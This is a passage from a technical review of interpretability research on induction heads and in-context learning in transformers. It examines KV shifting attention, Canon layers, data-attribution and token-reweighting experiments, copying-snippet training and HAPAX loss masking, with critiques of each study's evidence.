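The public evidence on when the heads form stops at models of about 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt tracked the heads in Pythia 6.9B, and *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) follows heads that copy tokens and heads that copy concepts through the training of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo-2 7B. Tigges and colleagues included a 12-billion-parameter model in their tests of task performance but left it out of their search for circuits because of the compute required.

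The largest model in these studies with both in-context learning and prefix-matching scores on record is still Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model from 2022, which has 14 snapshots. The same kind of experiment could produce a better record with more frequent snapshots. At a million tokens per step, saving a model of that size every 100 steps during its first 10 billion tokens would give about 100 snapshots, while the 2022 series has only a handful in that period.

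## Shifted keys and values in models of 2.9 and 19 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues tried smeared keys only in models with one or two layers. The closest large-scale experiment is by Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan, who trained models of 2.9 and 19 billion parameters with and without a similar change to attention. The changed models scored higher on benchmarks. Evidence of co-perturbation would require the change to shift both the formation of induction heads and the gain in in-context learning, but the researchers tracked neither during training.

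### Four free numbers

In KV shifting attention, each position's key and value both take in something from the position before:

new key at position j = α₁ × (key at j) + α₂ × (key at j − 1)

new value at position j = β₁ × (value at j) + β₂ × (value at j − 1)

Xu and colleagues draw α₁ and β₁ at random between 0 and 1 and set α₂ and β₂ so that each pair of weights sums to 1. The new key therefore starts as a smeared key. Training can then change all four weights freely, even to below zero, whereas a smeared key always remains a weighted average. In a trial with 1.5-billion-parameter models, forcing the weights to stay between 0 and 1, or each pair to keep summing to 1, did not improve learning.

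The change adds almost no capacity. In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, every five heads share one set of keys and values, which makes 128 key-value pairs across 32 layers. The method adds four parameters for each pair, or 512 in total.

Random initialization also gives the model an early advantage at induction. A head can do induction within a single layer if its keys come mostly from the previous position and its values don't. With uniform draws, about eight of the 128 pairs, or one in 16, start with α₁ below a quarter and β₁ above three quarters. If in-context learning is poor early in training because the model lacks induction heads, the shifted model's in-context learning score should rise much sooner than the ordinary model's.

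### What the small experiments suggest

On random sequences, one shifted layer learned induction faster than two ordinary layers, but shifting didn't help models memorise three-token phrases. In the 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues say they think shifting helps by separating a token's key from its value, so that a head can find one token and copy the next. They conclude that it doesn't help by blending neighbouring tokens. But they also suggest that the width of the network or its MLPs may limit the memorising task, in which case no change to attention could have helped.

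Two other results fit their explanation better. At 1.5 billion parameters, mixing three or four neighbouring positions worked no better than mixing two, which is consistent with induction needing an offset of only one. On a task that chains several lookups, ordinary five-layer models got much worse beyond eight steps, while shifted five-layer models still made few errors at 16.

The 2025 version also compares shifted keys and shifted values separately, in models of 0.2 billion parameters. The key-only model is closest to smeared keys. This table gives the final validation loss in nats at the learning rate that suited all four designs best:

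| Context length in tokens | Ordinary | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.4505 | 3.4531 | 3.4425 | 3.4381 |
| 512 | 3.3605 | 3.3570 | 3.3489 | 3.3686 |
| 1,024 | 3.3080 | 3.3038 | 3.2915 | 3.2983 |
| 2,048 | 3.2813 | 3.2733 | 3.2622 | 3.2618 |
| 4,096 | 3.2627 | 3.2564 | 3.2658 | 3.2404 |

Shifting only the keys lowers the loss by at most 0.008 nats, and shifting only the values does better at four of the five lengths. Shifted values alone don't give a layer an induction head, because a head that finds the earlier A would then copy the token before it. Xu and colleagues suggest shifted values might serve as a check on induction. The model would guess the next token, look up what preceded that token earlier in the text, and compare this with the current token. They don't test whether trained heads do this. Each figure comes from a single run, and at 512 tokens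 the fully shifted model is worse than the ordinary one, so small differences in the table may be noise.

The same table gives the paper's closest measure of in-context learning. Lengthening the context from 256 to 4,096 tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 0.188 nats and the fully shifted model's by 0.198. The shifted model gains slightly more from longer texts, but the extra 0.01 nats is much smaller than the rise of about 0.25 nats during the phase change in the 2022 models. The two measures also aren't quite the same, because the researchers trained a separate model for each context length instead of comparing early and late tokens in one model.

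### Higher benchmark scores

For the large models, Xu and colleagues report an average over eight benchmarks at three points in training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary | Shifted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion | 340 billion | 32.48 | 36.46 | 3.98 |
| 2.9 billion | 420 billion | 34.08 | 36.55 | 2.47 |
| 2.9 billion | 500 billion | 36.45 | 38.57 | 2.12 |
| 19 billion | 160 billion | 36.43 | 37.74 | 1.31 |
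| 19 billion | 180 billion | 36.83 | 37.74 | 0.91 |
| 19 billion | 200 billion | 38.06 | 38.83 | 0.77 |

The shifted model is ahead throughout, but its lead shrinks at both sizes. At 19 billion parameters, more than half of the final lead comes from one benchmark, ARC-Challenge. The ordinary model scores 25.78 there, about what it would get by guessing among four answers. The average lead on the other seven benchmarks is 0.37 points.

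The researchers trained each of the four large models only once. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the random initialization or data order can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. An average over eight benchmarks should vary less than that, but a lead of 0.77 points from one run of each model is still weak evidence.

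Xu and colleagues also trained a third model with 19 billion parameters, in which they shifted the queries as well as the keys and values. They stopped training it after 180 billion tokens. Its training loss was similar to that of the model with only shifted keys and values, but it did worse than the ordinary model on benchmarks, which is another reason for caution.

The evidence from training loss is stronger. At 1.5 billion parameters, the shifted model had a lower loss than the ordinary one with each of five random seeds, and when the researchers continued one comparison to 30 billion tokens, the gap in validation loss did not close. Shifting very probably improves language modelling, but it is still unclear how much of the improvement has to do with induction.

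### The value of examples in the prompt

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, allows a more direct check. Xu and colleagues tested the two 2.9-billion-parameter models on it in three formats: multiple choice after five solved examples, multiple choice with no examples, and a cloze format that drops the multiple choice to test knowledge more directly.

| Format | Ordinary | Shifted | Difference |
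|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze, no examples | 30.41 | 32.17 | 1.76 |
| Multiple choice, no examples | 33.14 | 37.13 | 3.99 |
| Multiple choice, five examples | 37.26 | 40.88 | 3.62 |

Five examples raise the ordinary model's score by 4.12 points and the shifted model's by 3.75. The shifted model's lead is therefore about the same with or without examples. If shifting mainly improved the model's ability to learn from examples, the shifted model should gain more from them. The difference between the gains is too small to show that examples help the shifted model less, but it doesn't support the researchers' statement that shifting enhances in-context learning.

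The gain from switching from cloze to multiple choice seems to fit the researchers' explanation better. The switch adds 2.73 points to the ordinary model's score and 4.96 to the shifted model's. The researchers suggest that the shifted model compares the options in the prompt more easily, which would be a use of earlier text. But it may simply be further along in learning the multiple-choice format. The ordinary model's score with five examples rose from 30.34 to 37.26 over the last 80 billion training tokens, so this ability was still improving quickly, and a model that trains somewhat faster would be ahead for a while on any such ability.

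Even a larger benefit from examples would not have shown that induction heads were responsible, because Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

### Where the four numbers settled

The learned weights show how the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model uses the shift. Xu and colleagues counted how often each position's own key or value had a larger weight than the previous position's.

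| | Own value has the larger weight | Previous value has the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Own key has the larger weight | 50 | 9 |
| Previous key has the larger weight | 17 | 52 |

Only the 17 pairs in the lower left have the arrangement that lets a single layer do induction. The random draws at the start of training would put about 32 pairs in each cell, so training roughly halved the number in this arrangement. Most of the others moved to the two cells where key and value come mainly from the same token, as in ordinary attention. After 20 billion tokens, 90 pairs were already in those two cells.

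One of the 17 pairs, in layer 17, has weights of 0.08 and 0.43 for the keys and 0.34 and −0.15 for the values. If the text contains A B and A comes up again, a head using this pair can match on A, copy B and, because of the negative weight, subtract some of A. This is only a rough description, because the vectors in a layer this deep hold much more than the identity of a token.

Induction could still play a large role despite this count. A model may need only a few induction heads, and since five heads share each pair, up to 85 of the model's 640 heads could use the favourable arrangement. The other heads can still do induction in the ordinary way. But training didn't generally push pairs towards induction, although one might expect it to if induction were the main benefit of the shift. Prefix-matching scores would show which heads do induction, but neither version of the paper gives any.

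### A more stable model

Shifting also makes training more stable, which could raise benchmark scores without any change to induction. With a learning rate of 0.01, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged in all five runs (its loss rose sharply instead of falling), while the shifted model kept learning in all five. Xu and colleagues suggest that mixing neighbouring keys and values smooths them at the start of training, which makes optimization easier.

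The 2.9-billion-parameter models trained at a learning rate of 0.0008, four times the rate of the 19-billion-parameter ones, and the researchers think this is partly why shifting helped the smaller model more. If so, some of the 2.12-point lead from shifting in the smaller model reflects how well each design trains at a high learning rate. One way to separate the two effects would be to test a change that stabilises training equally well but gives no access to the previous token's key.

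### Benchmarks come too late to show timing

Co-perturbation is a claim about when, or whether, in-context learning improves. Deep models can form induction heads in the ordinary way with or without the shift, so the effect to look for is an earlier phase change. The main window Olsson and colleagues give for this change ends at 5 billion tokens. At 16.8 million tokens per step, the 2.9-billion-parameter model reached that point after about 300 steps. Its first published benchmark scores come at 340 billion tokens.

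By 340 billion tokens, both models had probably had induction heads for hundreds of billions of tokens. In the 2022 models, the in-context learning score stayed level after the phase change. The late benchmark scores might look much the same whether shifting halved the time to the phase change or left it unchanged. A lead this late in training, or the lack of one, therefore isn't evidence of whether shifting moved the phase change.

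Published loss curves can't supply the missing evidence either. The warm-up lasted at least 600 steps, or 10 billion tokens, so the learning rate was still rising at 5 billion tokens. An early difference in loss between the two models could therefore come from how they respond to a rising learning rate.

Studying the 0.2-billion-parameter models would take much less compute. They train on about 2.6 billion tokens with public code called BlaGPT, which takes about two hours on eight GPUs, according to Xu and colleagues. Small models in 2022 went through the phase change after around this many tokens. Saving a snapshot every 50 steps would give about 100 per run, enough to compare prefix matching and the in-context learning score in ordinary and shifted models over several random seeds. It would make sense to train somewhat longer, in case the ordinary model goes through the phase change late.

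### Canon layers

Other designs make it easy to look up a neighbouring token. An automated search for better architectures had produced one by 2021 that mixes neighbouring queries, keys and values. Allen-Zhu proposed a broader version called Canon layers in 2025. A Canon layer adds to each vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it, with separate learned weights for every coordinate. It can go in four places in each layer of a transformer: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the MLP, and inside the MLP. All four together add at most 0.15% to the number of parameters.

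The evidence that Canon layers help is much stronger than the evidence that KV shifting does. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained 16 transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens, with two learning rates for each design. In each of four combinations of size and training length, the worst model with Canon layers beat the best one without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the average rose from 66.9 to 67.7. The model with Canon layers also reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score, 60.6, with about 28% fewer training tokens.

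Allen-Zhu uses induction to illustrate Canon layers. A Canon layer can replace a previous-token head, so attention in a later layer only has to find the match. But he calls the example "only illustrative". On tasks that chain several lookups, a Canon layer in the first block alone gave only a small fraction of the gain, and most of the gain came from later layers. If Canon layers helped only by giving each position information about the previous token, the first block should have provided most of the gain.

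The comparison also changes the position encoding at the same time as it adds Canon layers. The models with Canon layers apply rotary position encoding, the usual way of giving attention information about word order, to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, while the ordinary models apply it to all of them.

These experiments don't measure when the phase change happens either. Allen-Zhu tracked training loss, and measured benchmark scores at most once every 2,000 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter models, 2,000 steps is about 12.6 billion tokens, so even the first benchmark measurement would normally come after the phase change.

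### High benchmark scores with poor retrieval

The same experiments show directly that benchmark scores can poorly reflect how well a model uses its context. Besides transformers, Allen-Zhu trained 48 linear models, which keep a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token. With Canon layers, two of the three kinds of linear model had higher average benchmark scores than the transformers at every size.

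He then gave all the models a simple retrieval task. The text contains five people's birth years among unrelated passages from Wikipedia, and the model must complete a sentence about one of these people. With no unrelated text, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, both kinds of 8-billion-parameter transformer stayed above 97%, while the best linear model of that size fell to 68.2%.

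An induction head suits this task because the name in the question appeared earlier, with the answer shortly after it. Xu and colleagues cite *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) for the view that induction heads are a major reason transformers learn better from context than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. The linear models' results fit that view but don't test it, because attention also helps with retrieval in other ways. They do show that a model can improve on standard benchmarks and still be bad at a basic kind of in-context lookup, so a higher benchmark average can't replace the in-context learning score.

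Canon layers also seem to improve retrieval in transformers. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. But the full prompts at this length can exceed the 4,096-token sequences on which these transformers were trained, and at 5,000 tokens the transformers without Canon layers almost always failed. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better handling of unfamiliar positions, which the reduced position encoding also affects. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers with and without Canon layers were right at least 99.5% of the time, so any improvement there would be too small to see.

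Much larger models have since used similar designs. Allen-Zhu names two open ones. Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, mixes neighbouring keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B mixes neighbouring keys. To use such a model as evidence for co-perturbation, researchers would need an otherwise identical model without the mixing, and snapshots of both from early in training.

Baichuan's two 2.9-billion-parameter models and the 16 transformers with and without Canon layers are matched pairs that are already public. Their final weights can't show when induction heads formed, but researchers could compare prefix-matching scores within each pair. They could also delete the strongest induction heads in each model to see whether the one with the changed architecture relies on them more.

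## Moving induction heads by changing the training data

Researchers can also shift when induction heads form by changing how much text a model sees at each training step, or which text. If the heads cause in-context learning, the in-context learning score should shift with them. These experiments have the advantage of using ordinary transformers. But different data can teach a model many things besides induction, so a matching shift in the score may have another cause.

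### An equation for when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of passages per training step, and the context size C, the number of tokens per passage. Most of the models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the largest had 350 million. They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head, approximated the curve with three straight lines, and took the first corner as the point where induction heads start to form. An equation fitted to 35 models gives the number of training steps before that point:

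steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying by B × C, the number of tokens per step, gives the number of tokens:

tokens = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Larger batches make each step more useful, though not in proportion to the extra text. The effect is large in the runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three random seeds. These runs used the same two-layer architecture and passages of 1,024 tokens:

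| Passages per step | Steps before heads start to form | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 128 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 810 | 426 million |

Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. That figure overstates the fit, because both counts contain the factor B × C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. A stricter test is to fit the equation to 28 of the models and predict the number of steps for the other seven. Over five such splits, the equation explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of steps.

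Adding model size to the equation did not improve it, but the estimate is uncertain enough that a model ten times larger could need anywhere from about a quarter fewer steps to a third more. All six Pythia models had the same batch and context size, so the evidence above 350 million parameters comes from a single training setup. Very small models may be an exception. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* places the main rise in the induction score between steps 1,200 and 2,000 in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. The window it uses for the 160-million-parameter model ends before step 800.

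### What this means for a window stated in tokens

A window such as "2.5 to 5 billion tokens" applies to a particular training setup. The same architecture can start to form induction heads after 53 million tokens or after 426 million, depending only on the batch size. Laboratories may therefore report different windows for similar models, or the same window for models trained for very different numbers of steps.

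However, the equation doesn't account for the differences between laboratories' windows. For Hoogland and colleagues' model, it predicts a start at about step 1,400, but prefix matching began to rise at step 8,500, about six times as late. For Anthropic's models, which trained on about a million tokens per step, it predicts a start well below 1 billion tokens, earlier than either window in the 2022 paper. For OLMo 1B, it predicts 1 to 2 billion tokens, but Xu dates the circuit to 23 billion.

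The equation leaves out several differences between these models, including learning rate, warm-up length and vocabulary size. Aoyama and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over 10 million tokens, compared with 1.5 billion for Anthropic's small models. They also expect vocabulary size to affect timing, and Hoogland's model had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. The equation summarizes well how batch size and context size affect timing within one training recipe, but its constant probably changes with the recipe.

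The repeated runs provide an estimate of how much timing varies by chance, which the 2022 experiments lacked. Across seeds, the standard deviation was about 2% to 16% of the number of steps. If timing varies as little in Anthropic's models, a clearly earlier phase change in the two-layer smeared-key model is unlikely to be due to chance.

Aoyama and colleagues did not test whether in-context learning moved with the heads. They measured the final validation loss, and every model read the validation text in chunks of 64 tokens, which is too short to measure the gain between tokens 50 and 500. The loss was lowest with 64 passages per step and rose with larger batches, even though the heads formed after fewer steps, so earlier heads don't guarantee a better model. Even if the in-context learning score had moved with the heads, that would have been weak evidence about induction heads, because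 batch size affects how quickly a model learns almost everything.

### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

A more specific change is to alter how useful induction is in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues describe this usefulness with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

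They generated text with chosen values of both numbers, using word-pair statistics from real text, and trained 60 models on it. Reliability affected the final prefix-matching score more than twice as strongly as frequency did. Their fitted curve gives the combinations at which the score reaches one half:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

A reliability of 0.20 is enough when half of the tokens are repeats, but it has to be 0.37 when only a tenth are. This makes sense because a head that copies the previous continuation is right only as often as the text is reliable, so it makes many errors when repeats are frequent but unreliable.

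The researchers selected passages of real text to vary the share that contained a repeated pair, while keeping the batch and context size fixed. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and further, but had no clear effect on when the rise began. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, induction heads did not form.

Ordinary datasets differ widely on these measures. Reliability, measured in 1,024-token passages split with GPT-2's tokenizer, is 0.14 in the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used and 0.54 in the Pile, which includes code and other structured text. Tom Lieberum suspected that how readily the heads form depends on how useful repetition is. If so, the choice of dataset could be another reason that windows differ.

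### Tracing the passages that build a head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* starts from a particular induction head and looks for the training passages that contributed most to it. Retraining a model without each passage in turn would take far too much compute, so the researchers estimate the effect with an influence function:

influence of passage z = −(gradient of f)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z)

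Here f measures how much the head directly raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences. The gradients are taken with respect to that head's weights only. Training on z moves the weights to lower the loss on z, and the formula estimates whether this move would raise f. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss around the current weights, and its inverse adjusts the size of the move in each direction.

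For the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers scored all 1,024,000 passages from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 with the highest influence. They then retrained the model twice, once ignoring the gradients of the selected passages, which effectively deleted them, and once inserting extra copies of them at step 900. They did much the same with models of 31, 70 and 160 million parameters.

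Deleting the influential passages delayed or weakened the induction heads, while adding copies of those passages made the heads form sooner. Deleting or adding the same number of random passages had little effect. The scores in the altered runs eventually reached similar levels, so the influential passages mostly affected how fast the heads formed.

Many of the most influential passages were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings of meaningless characters. Repetition did not fully explain their influence, because a control set that matched the selected passages in repeated pairs and triples, among other properties, strengthened the induction heads less. Passages selected for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, roughly ten times as much as they affected most non-induction heads.

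Influence was spread evenly over the training steps. Influential passages from earlier or later steps also worked when the researchers used them to replace those from steps 1,400 to 1,500. No particular batch seems to have set off the change, which agrees with the evidence from models trained on text in a different order.

The heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of passages in the window. The batch-size equation makes this less surprising. Keeping one passage in 20 is similar to using a batch one-twentieth the size, which would raise the number of steps needed only about threefold, so the heads would form after roughly one-seventh as many tokens. The remaining 5% can largely sustain their development because ordinary text contains plenty of examples of induction, and large batches use many of them inefficiently.

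### Did in-context learning move with the traced passages?

The researchers also measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at token 500 of WikiText-2 articles with the average loss over the first 50 tokens. The gain from context rose when they strengthened induction heads with extra data and fell when they weakened the heads by deleting data. They show these changes as curves and don't state their size in the text.

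Induction heads and the in-context learning score moved together in both directions, with the architecture unchanged. Of the data interventions, this is probably the closest counterpart to the smeared-key experiment. The researchers call it direct causal evidence but acknowledge that there could be hidden confounders. I think that caveat weakens their claim considerably, because the intervention changes the data and the heads together. Repetitive passages might also improve other ways of using context, which would move the score in the same direction.

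The measure also adds some uncertainty. Its average over the first 50 tokens includes the opening words, which a model has almost no context to predict, so it counts improvement across the first few words. Olsson and colleagues' score leaves that improvement out. The measure can also rise because a model gets worse at predicting early tokens. In a separate check, overall loss on the larger WikiText-103 was nearly the same with and without added data. If the gain from context also rose in those models, the rise must have been small, brief, or offset by worse predictions elsewhere.

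The researchers varied the number of added passages from 12,500 to 100,000, and larger amounts of influential natural text strengthened the heads more. A stronger experiment would test whether the in-context learning score also changes more with larger amounts, and whether matched control passages change both measures less. Those results would make repetition in general a less plausible explanation, but the researchers' comparison with matched passages covers only the heads.

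The largest models retrained in these experiments had 160 million parameters. At that size, adding or removing data weakened some heads while strengthening others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. Tracking a single head could therefore misrepresent how much induction the model does. The researchers also traced influential passages in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain those models to test the passages' influence.

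### Reweighting individual tokens

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, choose training data by working backwards from the internal structure they want. Their method uses susceptibilities, which measure how a component of the model would respond to a small change in the data. To find the susceptibility of an attention head to a token, they vary the head's weights slightly around their trained values and record the loss:

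susceptibility = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

The covariance is positive if disturbing the head hurts this token more than the average token. The susceptibility is then negative, which suggests that the prediction depends on the head. Doing this for many tokens and heads produces a matrix χ. A small change dh in the weight given to each token should change the heads' measurements by

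dμ = χ dh

To get a desired change, the researchers invert this relation:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

The pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest reweighting that produces the change, if any reweighting can. The solution is simpler when χ is split into its main patterns, each of which pairs a group of heads with a group of tokens. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the second pattern pairs the induction circuit with tokens that continue a repeated sequence, so the method strengthens the circuit by giving those tokens more weight in training.

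As expected, giving the tokens more weight made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the circuit in the ordinary version of this kind of model forms over two stages that end at steps 9,000 and 17,500.

The theory does not guarantee this success, because its equation holds for very small changes in the data, while preventing a circuit from forming requires a large one. The equation also describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Wang and Murfet say that ordinary training is only thought to behave similarly. The experiment therefore tests the method as well as the circuit.

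The method selects precisely the tokens that earlier text helps to predict by induction. Giving them more weight favours every mechanism that predicts them, including the cruder copying heads of one-layer models, so the in-context learning score could improve even if the induction circuit contributed nothing. Training loss is also a poor way to compare the models, because reweighting changes the quantity that training minimises. A fair test must compare the two models' ordinary, unweighted loss on new text and check whether deleting the induction heads removes the difference.

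### Adding copying practice at equal compute

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) asked whether direct practice at copying makes models better at few-shot tasks. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile and mixed in snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other versions reversed the second copy or used a mixture of both directions. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of the same size trained for the same number of steps with the same compute.

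The effect on induction heads depended on model size. At 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the models trained with added snippets had strong induction heads two or three layers earlier, and slightly more of their selected heads showed induction. At 1 billion, the ordinary model had the earlier and higher peak, and 12 of its selected heads had a positive score, compared with six in the forward-copying model. The paper's summary that the snippets "reliably" increase induction-head activity is therefore too broad.

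"Earlier" here means in earlier layers, since the researchers examined the heads only at the end of training. Aoyama's equation predicts that heads start to form at about 110 million tokens for the batch and context size they used, and they trained even the smallest model on 2.6 billion. The final snapshot therefore can't show whether the snippets changed when the phase change happened.

Few-shot results on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed:

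| Parameters | Few-shot score, natural text only | Best score with snippets | Perplexity, natural text only | Perplexity, forward copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.5 billion | 23.6 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| 1 billion | 24.2 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a list, results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the snippets raised the average loss by 0.17, 0.11 and 0.06 nats at the three sizes. The models trained with snippets saw less natural text for the same compute, and Sabry and Belz acknowledge that this may explain part of the result. Copying practice could have improved performance while the reduction in natural text harmed it.

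These results don't show that the in-context learning score stayed the same. Few-shot accuracy can depend on function-vector heads, and perplexity averages over all positions, so a model's loss could fall more between tokens 50 and 500 even if its average loss is higher.

### Visible heads and load-bearing heads

Sabry and Belz call induction heads load-bearing if the model needs them for the task. A head can score highly on repeated random tokens without being load-bearing, because other parts of the model may do the same work. To test this on the 19 simpler tasks, they deleted the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer, which is one head per layer in models of these sizes. They then compared how much this hurt performance with the effect of deleting the same number of random heads.

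At every model size, deleting induction heads caused a larger relative drop in score for the ordinary model than for the others. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model's score fell by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model trained on forward copying. The researchers conclude that natural text produces a few essential induction heads, while added snippets distribute the same function across more heads.

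The random deletions make this conclusion less secure. In the smallest ordinary model, deleting random heads raised the score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. Subtracting the effect of random deletions gives the extra damage from deleting induction heads, in percentage points:

| Parameters | Natural text only | Forward copying | Reversed copying | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 39.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
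| 0.5 billion | 10.4 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 billion | 15.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 4.7 |

At 0.5 billion, forward copying now has the largest effect, and at 1 billion the effect in the ordinary model is only 1.9 points larger than with reversed copying. Induction heads matter more than random heads in every row, but the evidence that they matter most after training on natural text is weak.

A smaller drop also doesn't mean that a model uses induction less. If snippets create spare heads that can replace one another, as in Singh and colleagues' model, deleting one per layer will understate how much the model relies on induction. Deleting larger and larger groups of induction heads would distinguish reliance on a few particular heads from reliance on induction overall.

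### What data can isolate

Changing the data and changing the architecture leave open different alternative explanations. Training on repetitive text favors any mechanism that helps predict repetitions, including crude copying, and may also teach a model to pay more attention to distant text in general. Smearing the keys changes the architecture but not the training text or objective. However, it helps any circuit that looks up a token by its predecessor.

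An ordinary one-layer model would be a useful control for data experiments, because it learns crude copying but forms no induction heads. If extra repetition in the training data raised its in-context learning score as much as a two-layer model's, induction heads could not be the reason. If only the two-layer model's score rose, that would rule out crude copying as the reason, but not other circuits that need two layers.

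Another control is to delete the induction heads from models trained with and without the extra data, then compare the models' scores again. If the heads caused the difference in in-context learning, most of that difference should disappear. Researchers can also remove the training signal for copying to test how much in-context learning a model develops when training no longer rewards induction.

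## Training a model without credit for copying

A language model learns from its loss at every token, so researchers can discourage induction by omitting from the loss the tokens that induction would predict correctly. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* and called it HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. They have since revised the paper as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Its control was the ordinary billion-parameter model whose score jumped suddenly.

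HAPAX comes close to allowing composition while preventing induction heads. In that case, the chain predicts little gain from context, while the fork predicts almost the usual gain. The result depends on whether the correct answer in the test is already in the text or is new.

### Which tokens lose credit

A token gets no loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same passage. In this sentence, with each word treated as one token, the crossed-out words get no loss:

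the black cat saw the dog and then the ~~black~~ ~~cat~~ ran away

The second "black" completes the pair "the black", and the second "cat" completes "black cat". The last "the" still counts, because "then the" is new. The model can read the crossed-out words and use them to predict later ones, but it gets no credit for predicting them. In symbols, position j drops out of the loss if there is an earlier position i with

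(token at i − 1, token at i) = (token at j − 1, token at j)

HAPAX not only withholds credit for copying but also trains the model against it. When the model has to predict "dog", the current word is "the", which was followed earlier by "black". An induction head would predict "black", and this mistake would increase the loss. HAPAX leaves correct predictions of this kind out of the loss, so only the mistakes count. Wherever HAPAX scores the model, a token that has already followed the current one is never the right answer, so an ideal HAPAX model would give such tokens no probability.

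The rule doesn't match induction exactly. Most long passages contain "of the" many times, and the rule removes the loss on "the" after the pair's first occurrence, although even a one-layer model can predict the word from how common the pair is. The rule also keeps the loss on some words that a model can predict by copying. In "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to Mary", the last word counts because "to Mary" is new, so training still rewards name-mover heads.

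### The models and the controls

The main comparison uses two models with a billion parameters each, both trained on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile in 19,900 steps, with Pythia's settings. HAPAX left 31.7% of these tokens out of the loss. This percentage is better read as an upper limit on the share of positions that induction could have predicted correctly, because an induction head can't always predict which of several earlier continuations will come next. The researchers treat it as the share itself.

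A model that learns from a third fewer tokens might be worse at copying just because it has had less training. To test this, the researchers trained a third model, dropping the same number of tokens from each passage but choosing them at random. They trained it for only 5,000 steps, which covers the period when copying normally develops.

They also trained a stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX. "National" with and without a space in front are different tokens, so a model could still get credit for copying one as the other. The stricter rule treats two tokens as the same if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.3. Each token matches about four others on average, and the rule drops 52.5% of tokens. As a check at a larger size, they trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens.

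### Copying falls sharply

To measure copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and asked it to predict the 25th. By step 5,000, the ordinary model and the model with random masking both predicted it correctly almost every time.

| At step 5,000 | Ordinary | Random masking | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens | 93.7% | 93.5% | 13.3% |
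| Loss on new text, in nats | 2.67 | 2.70 | 3.76 |

Losing a third of the training signal therefore does almost no harm to copying. Copying declines in HAPAX because of which tokens it drops from that signal.

On new text, which includes repeated pairs, the HAPAX model's loss is 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's, which suggests how strongly HAPAX discourages predicting these pairs. If all of this difference falls on the 31.7% of tokens that HAPAX leaves out, the extra loss averages about 3.4 nats per token, so the ordinary model typically gives these tokens about 30 times as much probability as the HAPAX model does.

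HAPAX partly recovers its ability to copy random tokens later in training. Its accuracy is 86% below the ordinary model's at step 5,000 and 66% below at the end of training. The stricter version ends 89% below. On sequences taken from real articles, HAPAX's accuracy declines as training goes on, so it becomes less likely to repeat the kind of text it was trained on.

### Heads that match without copying

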